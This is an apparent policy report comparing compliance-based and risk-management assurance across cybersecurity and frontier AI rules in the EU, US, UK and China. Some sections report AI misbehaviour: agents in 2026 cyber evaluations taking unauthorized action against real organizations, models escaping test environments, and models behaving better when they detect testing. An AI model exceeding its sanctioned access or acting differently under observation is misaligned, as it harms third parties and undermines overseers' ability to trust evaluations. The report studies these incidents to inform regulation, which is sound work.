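Cyber Essentials, which the British government launched in 2014, is the best-known case for simple compliance rules. It requires five controls against common attacks: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user access, malware protection, and prompt security updates. For the basic certificate, an organization completes a questionnaire that an assessor reviews. The "Plus" version adds independent testing. Both certificates last a year.

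Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the UK government commissioned, cites insurers' 2022 claims data, in which certified organizations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. In a speech marking the scheme's tenth anniversary, which the government published as *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the minister gave a newer figure of 92% and said that the government could now prove the scheme worked.

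Neither figure proves this, because organizations that seek a certificate may already be more careful. Suppose that certification has no effect, and that each year careful organizations make one claim per 100 policies and careless ones make ten. If 90% of certified organizations and 10% of uncertified ones are careful, the certified group will still make 79% fewer claims (1.9 per 100 policies, compared with 9.1). Selection would have to be very strong to explain the whole gap, so the certificate may well help, but the insurance figures do not show how much.

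The evaluation gives some reason to suspect that organizations already inclined to adopt the controls were more likely to seek certification. Pye Tait asked certified organizations how fully they would have adopted each control without the scheme, and their average answers ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. It cautions that these organizations may have been overconfident, or more secure to begin with. Pye Tait also surveyed organizations that had never held a certificate, but could not match the two groups in detail.

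Two studies by Jose Such and colleagues, which Pye Tait summarizes, avoid this problem by testing the controls instead of comparing organizations. In 2015 they examined 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet and found that the controls mitigated 99% of them. In 2019 they studied 20 small and medium-sized businesses with a total of 137 vulnerabilities. The controls fully mitigated 69%, partly mitigated 29% and did nothing about 1.5%. These results are good evidence that the controls block common methods of attack, but they do not show how many breaches the controls prevent, because an attacker who cannot exploit one weakness may try another or trick an employee.

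Following the same organizations over time would help, but the government's longitudinal survey found that organizations were more likely to improve their adherence to the five controls after a damaging incident. If the incident was partly bad luck, the next year would probably have been better anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison would make the controls look more effective than they were.

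Government contracts could provide a fairer test. About 35% of the certified organizations surveyed said they first got a certificate mainly because government contracts required it. Researchers could compare these organizations' insurance claims with those of similar suppliers whose contracts did not require one. No such study seems to have been published.

Cyber Essentials also reaches few organizations. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 held a certificate in early 2024, fewer than 1% of those eligible. The scheme's five controls suit a rule that anyone can follow because so many attacks exploit the same basic weaknesses. Protecting an AI developer's model weights is partly a problem of this kind, but the developer also has to consider skilled attackers, whom Cyber Essentials is not meant to stop.

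### From instructions to outcomes for pipelines

The United States changed its approach to pipeline security within about a year. Colonial Pipeline carries nearly half of the fuel used on the East Coast. In May 2021, criminals attacked the company with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The company shut the pipeline for about five days. The attackers got in through an old remote-access account that required only a password.

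The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which had relied on voluntary pipeline guidelines, responded with mandatory directives. The first, in May, required operators of critical pipelines to report incidents and review their security. A second, in July, listed specific technical measures and deadlines.

Operators complained that many of these measures suited office computers better than the equipment that runs a pipeline. Unlike an office worker restarting a laptop after an update, an operator may have to test the update first and wait until the equipment can be safely interrupted. The concern was reasonable. Stevens and colleagues cite a 2008 incident in which a software update led a nuclear power plant to shut down. Operators could propose alternatives to TSA's measures, but they had to justify each one and TSA had to review it.

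In July 2022 TSA replaced the technical directive with one based on outcomes. Operators had to control access, monitor for intrusions, update software according to risk, and separate their office and control networks so that a breach of one would not stop the other. Each operator wrote its own plan, obtained TSA's approval, and then tested whether its measures worked. TSA said this would let operators use new technology and adapt to changing conditions.

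The new directive gave operators more freedom, but they had to write and defend their plans, and TSA needed staff who could judge them. Inspectors could still check compliance, but against each operator's approved plan instead of a common list. The directive's outcomes did not include a maximum acceptable chance of another shutdown, so the change added more risk management without an explicit criterion for acceptable risk.

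There is little public evidence about which version worked better. Attacks that stop a major pipeline are rare, and TSA replaced the July 2021 directive for all the operators it covered at once, so there is no comparison group. There is better evidence that a regulator that writes detailed rules quickly after a disaster may require measures that do not suit the equipment.

### The NIST Cybersecurity Framework and accepted risks

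The best-known American guide to managing cyber risk is voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, published its Cybersecurity Framework in 2014 and revised it in 2024. The framework groups security work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. An organization describes its current and desired practices, then uses its own assessment of risk to decide which gaps to close. NIST does not certify the result or say how much risk is acceptable.

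There seems to be no good evidence that adopting the framework reduces breaches. One difficulty is deciding what counts as adoption. Two hospitals could both use the framework, but one might close every serious gap while the other lists its gaps and leaves most of them open. Careful organizations are also more likely to adopt it, as with Cyber Essentials. Researchers can test whether the five controls in Cyber Essentials block an attack, but they cannot run that test on a framework that lets each organization choose its own.

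Lawmakers have used NIST's cybersecurity framework as a standard of compliance. Choi (2025), in *NISTs Software UnStandards*, describes a 2018 Ohio law that protects businesses from liability for data breaches if they have implemented appropriate controls, such as NIST's framework. A court may then have to decide whether a business implemented a framework that was designed to leave most decisions to the business.

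Voluntary standards can also have legal force without such a law. Kierans and colleagues explain that American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, even if most of an industry does less. In a 1932 case, a court held that a tugboat's owner had breached its duty of care because the boat had no working radio receiver, although tugboats commonly lacked one. Courts could come to treat NIST's separate framework for AI risk as evidence of reasonable practice.

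Managing risk also means leaving some problems unfixed. In "risk acceptance", a manager signs a statement that a known weakness is tolerable, usually for a limited time. This is often sensible, because no organization can fix everything at once. But it can become a way to postpone a fix indefinitely.

Suppose replacing an insecure payroll system would cost $200,000. The security team estimates a 2% chance of a breach each year and a loss of $5 million if one occurs, so the expected loss is $100,000 a year. A manager who compares one year's expected loss with the full cost of replacement will accept the risk. If the manager repeats the comparison every year, the company will still have the old system after five years, and its expected losses over that time will total $500,000.

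Accepted risks also add up. If a company accepts 100 independent weaknesses, each with a 2% yearly chance of causing a breach, it has an 87% chance of at least one breach a year. The company may also ignore losses to other people, such as employees whose bank details are stolen. AI Frontiers makes a similar point about AI: if a terrorist uses a model to develop a biological weapon, most of the harm falls on society, not the developer.

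Nobody seems to have measured how often companies misuse risk acceptance like this. But compliance regimes allow similar delays. Stevens and colleagues found that an agency that broke the tax standard could ask for a six-month waiver to keep its access to tax data, and that the standard didn't limit the number of renewals. An assessor in the card industry told them that companies often put off fixing problems until the month or so before an inspection. Limiting renewals would help in both cases, as would requiring companies to report the combined risk from all the weaknesses they have accepted.

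### Fixing flaws after release

Kierans and colleagues draw three duties for AI developers from cybersecurity: to keep monitoring their systems, to coordinate the handling of vulnerability reports, and to fix what they find. In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw to the developer privately and publishes it only after the developer has had time to fix it. Estonia's experience with the ROCA vulnerability shows that coordinated disclosure also depends on knowing who uses the faulty component.

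Fixing a model can be much harder than fixing ordinary software. A programmer can often correct a flaw by changing a few lines of code, then check that the attack no longer works. If someone finds wording that gets around a model's refusals, the developer can block that wording, but a slightly different request may still succeed. Retraining the model may block more of these variations but can also change its other behaviour. A regulator that set a deadline for fixes would need to test each fix with new attacks, because a model could resist the original attack and still have the underlying weakness.

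## Which approach do current frontier AI rules take?

Most of the frontier AI rules that governments had adopted by late 2026 require developers to manage risk but let them decide how much risk is acceptable. Developers therefore do a kind of risk management, but officials and auditors usually assess compliance, mainly by checking whether developers did what they promised. A law can contain both kinds of provision, so the table classifies individual provisions.

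| Provision | What it requires | Who sets the standard | Verdict | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for high-risk systems (postponed) | Meet requirements on data, human oversight, accuracy and so on | Lawmakers and standards bodies | The system conforms | Usually the provider, with regulators able to check later |
| EU Code of Practice: acceptance decision | Determine that a model's risks are acceptable before release | The developer, which must justify its criteria | The remaining risk is acceptable | The European Commission; sometimes outside evaluators |
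| US state laws: safety frameworks | Publish a framework and follow it | The developer | The developer followed its framework | State officials |
| Illinois: annual audit (from 2028) | Hire an independent auditor | The statute and the developer's framework | The developer substantially complied | The auditor and state officials |
| White House accord | Set up four layers of controls and audits | The companies, with minimum standards due in January 2027 | The controls work as intended | Internal teams, outside auditors and board committees |
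| China: content tests | Give acceptable answers to at least 90% of sampled questions | A national standard | The service passes | The provider or a hired assessor, then the regulator |

### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are used for certain sensitive tasks, such as sorting job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Providers of these systems must meet requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. They show this through a conformity assessment, then sign a declaration and attach the CE mark, which is also used on toys. For most standalone systems, the provider does the assessment itself. Notified bodies, the private organizations that certify medical devices, help assess some biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside assessment.

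This is compliance-based assurance, but one requirement is that the provider run a risk-management system and judge the residual risk acceptable. As with ISO 14971, the provider decides what level of risk is acceptable, and an assessor can confirm that the provider made this judgement without agreeing with it.

Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). One major reason was that Europe's standards bodies had not finished the technical standards. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and without a standard a provider has to guess which test and score would satisfy a regulator.

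The rules for high-risk systems affect frontier models only indirectly. A company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model has to assess the tool. The model's developer has separate duties, which began to apply in August 2025.

### The Code of Practice, step by step

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares frontier AI rules, lists four extra duties for developers of such models: evaluating the model, assessing and mitigating its risks, reporting serious incidents, and keeping it secure.

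The Act describes these duties only broadly and leaves the details to a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Developers that sign the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance, while others must do so in some other way. In 2025 Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Under that chapter, the developer first writes a safety framework. It then identifies each model's systemic risks, which must include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, plus any others it finds. The developer gathers information about each risk, tests the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates its likelihood and severity.

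The developer then has to decide whether the risks are acceptable, normally by defining tiers for each risk. The tiers must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities, and they must include at least one that the model has not reached. For the imagined biology model, the first tier might be explaining textbook virology, the second helping a novice through laboratory work, and the third helping an expert design a new pathogen.

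If the model has reached the second tier, the developer must explain why its safeguards make the risk acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin in case its tests missed some of the model's ability. If the risk is acceptable, the developer can go ahead. Otherwise it must add safeguards, or restrict or withhold the model, then repeat the assessment. The developer reports its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

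These steps amount to risk-management-based assurance, including an explicit acceptance decision, which the American laws lack. But the Code lets the developer choose the acceptance criterion. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that developers have to justify their criteria but have some discretion over what counts as adequate justification.

Martino Lena cites OpenAI's testing of its GPT-6 Astra model, which sometimes refused to attempt dangerous tasks. OpenAI counted each refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30. Its score is 70% if refusals count as successes, 57% if they are left out, and 40% if they count as failures. If a risk tier begins at 60%, the model reaches it only when refusals count as successes. OpenAI chose the cautious method, but a developer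 could choose a less cautious one and present the choice as a technical detail.

Martino Lena also notes that OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor and released the model anyway, relying mainly on its alignment. Better science could show how far monitoring had weakened, but not how much weakening to accept. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points where developers make such choices and have each developer explain its choice at every point. This would expose a developer that was much less cautious than its rivals, but would be less useful if all the leading developers were accepting too much risk.

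### Models similar to ones already judged safe

The Code requires outside evaluation of a model unless, according to CSIS, the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the developer cannot find qualified evaluators. Even with these exceptions, companies objected that the requirement went beyond the AI Act, while the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who led the group drafting the part on technical mitigations, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

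The exception for similar models resembles the American 510(k) route for medical devices. A developer compares the new model with a "safe reference model", which can be one that went on sale before the Code came out. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must not know of any other difference likely to increase the risk. The developer can disregard small gains in capability that do not materially increase risk.

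The exception is sensible for a slightly cheaper or faster version of an existing model, since qualified evaluators are scarce. The Code also bars a model from serving as a reference if there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. That protection was missing when regulators cleared hip implants based on designs that surgeons had abandoned. The exception's safety then depends on whether the benchmarks would detect a dangerous difference, because a developer cannot disclose a difference it has not noticed.

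### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. Martino Lena describes its powers to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, such as restricting a model or withdrawing it from the market. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

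European officials can therefore reject a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable, which is the strongest power of this kind in the rules compared here. Little public evidence yet shows how they will use it. They would probably find it easier to prove that a developer broke its own framework than that the framework allowed too much risk, because neither the Act nor the Code sets a numerical limit on risk. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. The teams would see more evidence, but they would still need a way to decide how much risk was too much.

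### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are very similar. They apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that can become less effective as training becomes more efficient. The main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, sets out the differences.

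| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | From January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

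The Californian law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including setting capability thresholds, applying safeguards, protecting its model weights and managing risks from using models internally. The developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new model.

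The law does not require a company's approach to be good. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, argues that a company could in effect write that it does almost nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. A company can also drop a commitment by publishing a new framework. It must justify a material change within 30 days but does not need state approval. The law permits changes like Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to stop committing to meet all of its safety standards on its own.

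The text of New York's law goes slightly further. The amended law, published by the New York State Senate, requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject. More importantly, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules. That office might eventually specify what a framework must contain, but the law does not set a level of acceptable risk.

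Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit. Under its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The auditor sees unredacted documents and cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. These protections are better than those that applied to the auditors who gave Peanut Corporation of America high scores, but the developer still chooses and pays its auditor.

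Suppose a developer's framework promises to test each model with 200 questions about biological weapons and to release it if a committee considers the risk "manageable". An auditor could confirm that staff asked all 200 questions and that the committee met and recorded the risk as "manageable". The developer would have complied, even though 200 safe answers can only rule out a failure rate above about 1.5%. The auditor can recommend improvements to the developer's policies for ensuring compliance, but the Illinois law does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework is adequate.

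### Ways to challenge a bad framework

This leaves officials one indirect way to challenge a developer's risk judgement. The California and Illinois laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are made in good faith and are reasonable under the circumstances. If a developer claimed, with almost no evidence, that its model posed very little risk, a court might have to decide whether the claim was reasonable. The court would then be making a judgement about risk, though a developer could avoid this by saying less about its model's risks.

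The definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information that is publicly available in a similar form, but only if the source is not a foundation model, the kind of broadly trained model the laws cover. A developer therefore cannot use this exclusion by arguing that a rival's chatbot already gives the same answers, so new models do not become part of the baseline for judging later ones.

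California's definition of a reportable incident is much less helpful. An incident generally has to involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can also qualify, but only if it materially increases catastrophic risk. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover OpenAI's 2026 hacking incident. The EU's Code, by contrast, calls for developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

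Missing incidents are a serious problem because the main argument for these laws is that they produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that policymakers may lock in bad rules if they act too early and may leave the public exposed if they wait. California's answer is to trust companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies verify their claims. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank AEI, also considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

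Starting with transparency made sense because nobody knew in 2025 which detailed requirements would work. So far, though, California relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. State officials receive summaries and incident reports, but SB 53 does not require outside testing. The Carnegie report concludes that California needs stronger evaluation and must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

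Political history helps explain the gap. CSIS found that the most demanding proposals failed, while laws that mirrored existing company practice passed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. Legislators added third-party evaluation to both SB 53 and the RAISE Act but later removed it.

Newsom has since moved towards stricter rules. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published on 18 November, recommends that the state, not companies, set baseline standards. Independent testers would check models throughout training and use. The state could order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

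If the legislature adopted these recommendations, auditors could judge developers against a public standard instead of the developers' own promises. Moses (2026) observes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California currently has no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. One new law creates a voluntary scheme for state-approved verification organizations and another requires AI auditors to register from 2029, but neither requires developers to hire these auditors.

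### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

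1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all these teams and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

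The fourth layer addresses the failure at the Boar's Head meat plant, where inspectors reported problems that nobody fixed. The accord makes a specific group responsible for acting on bad findings, but that group is part of the company that would lose money from a delay.

Auditors under the accord judge whether the controls work, which is a test of compliance. Controls that pass could still reliably enforce a limit that is far too high.

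The accord's closest thing to a fixed safety requirement is that companies should ensure their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models escaped their test environments. An unauthorized break-in is much easier to recognize than an unacceptable level of risk, so a company could clearly pass or fail this requirement if the companies agreed on how to test for it.

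The accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The administration later set deadlines. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report from December 2026, the six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027. Until those standards exist, auditors will have to rely on each company's own controls or bring their own criteria.

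### Have federal officials held back models?

In the documented cases, US officials have restricted who gets access to certain models and when. That is narrower than deciding which models companies can release, which some reports suggest Washington already does.

In April 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos model only to a small group, after reports that it could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS, Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, then said officials were considering an order under which such models would be released "after they've been proven safe". The June order instead set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government early access. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, also has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release.

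On 12 June the government went further with an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites a Politico report that in September the White House asked companies to withhold new models from British government testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The testers got their access back after 17 days.

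Officials do not seem to have published the criteria for either decision. The directive sorted users by citizenship, which is at best a rough guide to who would misuse a model. Federal reviewers may well have used careful tests and estimates, but without a published requirement or risk limit, a developer cannot know what it has to show, and outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers were too strict or too lenient.

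### The United Kingdom

Britain has some of the most experienced government testers of frontier models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its AI Security Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. But no law requires developers to share their models with the institute, so it depends on companies' goodwill and, as the September episode showed, on the American government.

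The House of Commons committee report *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) found that acceptable harms and risk thresholds remain undefined, which limits how anyone can use the institute's results. For example, if its testers found that a model raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory task from 5% to 8%, they could report the increase, but ministers have not stated what increase would be too large. It would therefore be unclear whether the result was a reason to stop the release or a minor point in a technical report.

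The institute prefers encouraging best practice to imposing mandates. This has some advantages while tests are changing quickly, because a law can keep requiring a test that is no longer useful. It also helps the institute keep the companies' cooperation. But the government could define acceptable harm without prescribing any particular test, much as the Health and Safety Executive does for industrial hazards.

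### China

China has the clearest compliance-based rules of the major AI powers. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities before offering generative AI services that could influence public opinion. A 2024 technical document, which later became a national standard, lists 31 risks, including banned political content, discrimination, and violations of privacy or intellectual property.

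The standard sets numerical pass marks. An assessor draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the service's answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The last requirement stops a company from passing by making its model refuse almost everything.

A company knows what it has to achieve, and a regulator can repeat the test. The usual measurement problems still apply. For example, a service that gives acceptable answers 89% of the time has about a one in six chance of passing a 1,000-question test by luck. The pass marks suit common, limited harms better than catastrophic ones. A regulator might tolerate a chatbot that answers one in ten questions about consumer rights unacceptably, but the same failure rate on questions about growing a pathogen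 would make the safeguard almost useless against anyone willing to ask several times.

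## How does each approach fail when models are new in kind?

Developers and regulators can reuse existing tests, rules and estimates for a new model as long as it resembles earlier ones. A model is new in kind when it differs enough to make that reuse unreliable, and it can differ in several ways.

The simplest way for a model to be new in kind is to have a new ability. If the successor to the imagined biology model can operate a robotic laboratory, a test of what it tells a human novice leaves out the larger danger. A model can also reach an old ability in a new way. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that standard tests cap how much computing an agent can use on a task, and that raising the cap changes which tasks it can solve. A model could therefore fail a dangerous task under the evaluators' cap and succeed for a user who gives it more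 computing, with no change to its weights.

The setting can be new as well. Unlike a chatbot, whose answers a person has to act on, an agent acts on its own, sometimes for hours, with tools such as a web browser. A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes AI systems as typically aware of being tested and better behaved as a result. METR was considering highly realistic simulations as a remedy but did not know whether they were feasible. Rost argues that even full access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve this problem.

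### The 10²⁶ threshold

A compliance rule can fail because it doesn't cover a new kind of model. The clearest example is a rule that uses training compute to decide which models to regulate. Compute is an attractive measure because a developer can count it before anyone tests the model, and because for years the models trained with the most compute were generally the most capable.

The state laws in California, New York and Illinois set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Kaplan disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that set new performance records, were trained with less. Anthropic clarified that its figures include reinforcement learning, according to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). California's law counts that computing too, so a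 difference in accounting does not explain why the models fell below the threshold. A commenter on the post guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded it.

California's law places its main duties on developers that have enough revenue and have trained at least one model using more than 10²⁶ operations. But the safety framework a developer publishes has to apply only to its models above that threshold. The New York and Illinois laws are very similar. A large company can therefore be subject to one of these laws because of one huge model and have no duty to include its smaller models in the framework, however capable they are.

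The EU's AI Act also classifies the model and places the duties on its developer, but its training-compute threshold is ten times lower and it has no revenue test. The European Commission can designate models below the threshold, so a capable model is not automatically exempt because it was trained with less compute.

凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He said that a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone could miss capable models and had left an incident connected with Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside regulation. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported California's law. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers' models.

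A lower threshold would help for a while. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold in about 15 months. California's governor signed the law in September 2025, so a threshold of 10²⁵ would roughly restore the law's original coverage. The same gap would reopen after another 15 months.

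David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10²⁵ operations could burden smaller developers and give richer laboratories an advantage. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he also said the threshold is about 100 times below the roughly 10²⁷ operations associated with leading models. Limiting the duties to large developers, as Anthropic proposes, would address much of this objection, but it would still leave out a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply.

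A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that the number of notable models above 10²⁶ operations would grow from about ten in 2026 to over 200 by 2030 (61 to 528 across scenarios). It concluded that regulators would have to cope with the larger number or raise the threshold. Its estimates of training compute may be too high if other developers are as efficient as Anthropic, but the trend is probably right.

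Epoch AI gives a reason to raise the threshold and McCandlish gives a reason to lower it. They differ because a threshold can serve two purposes. A regulator that wants to cover only the leading models should raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow, and Epoch AI expected them to grow 4.6-fold a year. To cover every model with a particular dangerous ability, the regulator should instead lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. After two years the first threshold would be 21 times higher and the second 36 times lower, a gap of about 760-fold, so a single threshold can't serve both purposes for long.

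*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) anticipated part of the problem. It recommends using compute only to find models that deserve closer scrutiny, updating the threshold, and adding other measures to it. But a capable model below the threshold never gets that scrutiny, even if it is dangerous. Developers also usually keep their training compute secret. Outsiders had overestimated Anthropic's, so they could not tell how many of its models the threshold missed until the company told them.

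### Tests that expire and requirements with gaps

A rule may still cover a model after the test the rule relies on has stopped measuring the hazard. Ho and colleagues note that most AI benchmarks saturate within years or even months. If the imagined biology model and its successor both score 98% on a virology test, the test cannot show that the successor is far more useful in a laboratory.

METR has had this problem with its time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. METR added longer tasks in January 2026, but by its February report the enlarged set was already nearly saturated. METR (2026) acknowledges that it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. Its upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was still 2.3 times its best estimate.

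Even randomized trials can become less reliable as AI changes. METR had been measuring how much AI speeds up programmers by having them do some tasks without it. During a follow-up study, some programmers declined to take part, or held back tasks, because they expected AI to do that work faster. AI helped less with the remaining tasks, so the trial probably underestimated the speed-up. Some programmers also ran several agents at once, which made the time spent on each task hard to interpret.

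A requirement can also leave out a new hazard even when its test works well. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) give the example of AI that does AI research. They point out that rules triggered by public release do not address the risks of using a model inside the company that built it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. ISO/IEC 42001 auditors check a company's processes but not whether its staff understand AI-written code, so a company could keep its certificate while its engineers lost track of what they were building.

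### Estimating risk without a past

Risk management can also miss new hazards. If a hazard isn't on the assessor's list, a model that poses it can still pass a careful assessment. An assessor is freer than a certifier to add a hazard as soon as someone thinks of it, but must then estimate its likelihood, often with no past cases.

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, and their regulators have published guidance on managing the risk that these models are wrong. A bank can detect such errors from past loans in the course of ordinary business, without a disaster. If a model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers will default, the bank expects about 200 defaults. If 300 default, the bank can be almost certain that the model is wrong, because chance would usually move the number by only about 14.

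American bank regulators revised this guidance in 2026 and left out generative AI and AI agents, which they called "novel and rapidly evolving". Bodkin and colleagues see this as a sign that even the most mature risk-management discipline has not covered these systems. The exclusion shows that regulators with decades of experience were unwilling to extend methods designed for credit models to AI agents. It doesn't show that risk management can't work for these systems, and it doesn't forbid banks from using them. Excluding them is better than pretending the old methods apply, but it leaves banks without this guidance for the models they understand least.

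Developers can also change the acceptance criterion more easily when no past cases support an estimate. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic stopped promising to meet all of its safety standards on its own, for fear of leaving the frontier to less careful rivals. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

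Anthropic's argument may be correct, but every leading developer can make it at the same time. If five companies each relax their criteria because of the other four, the accepted level of risk rises without anyone deciding that the higher level is tolerable. If the technology were familiar, accident figures would eventually show that the companies had gone too far, but when models are new in kind, each company can correctly say that the evidence is unclear.

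### The 2026 evaluation incidents

Several incidents in 2026 tested these assumptions. AI agents acted on real computer systems during evaluations of their hacking ability, and in four cases at Anthropic, they gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an outside partner had built the tests and that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. However, a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. They were also running without their usual cyber safeguards, which is standard for such tests.

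AISI's incident differed in that AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* states that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in ten of 122 runs. Nine of those ten were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI found no real-world harm.

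Anthropic wrongly assumed that the test network was sealed off. A compliance check could have caught this error. Before each run, a technician could try to reach an outside address from inside the network and cancel the run if the attempt succeeded. This check does not require understanding the model, so it works equally well however new the model is.

The same check would not have helped AISI, which already knew that its agents were online but wrongly expected them to use the internet only for the exercise. Someone doing a risk assessment could have questioned that expectation, and even a rough estimate would have been enough. If they had put the chance of serious misbehaviour at only 1% per run, compared with the actual rate of about 8%, the chance of at least one such run in 122 would have been 71%.

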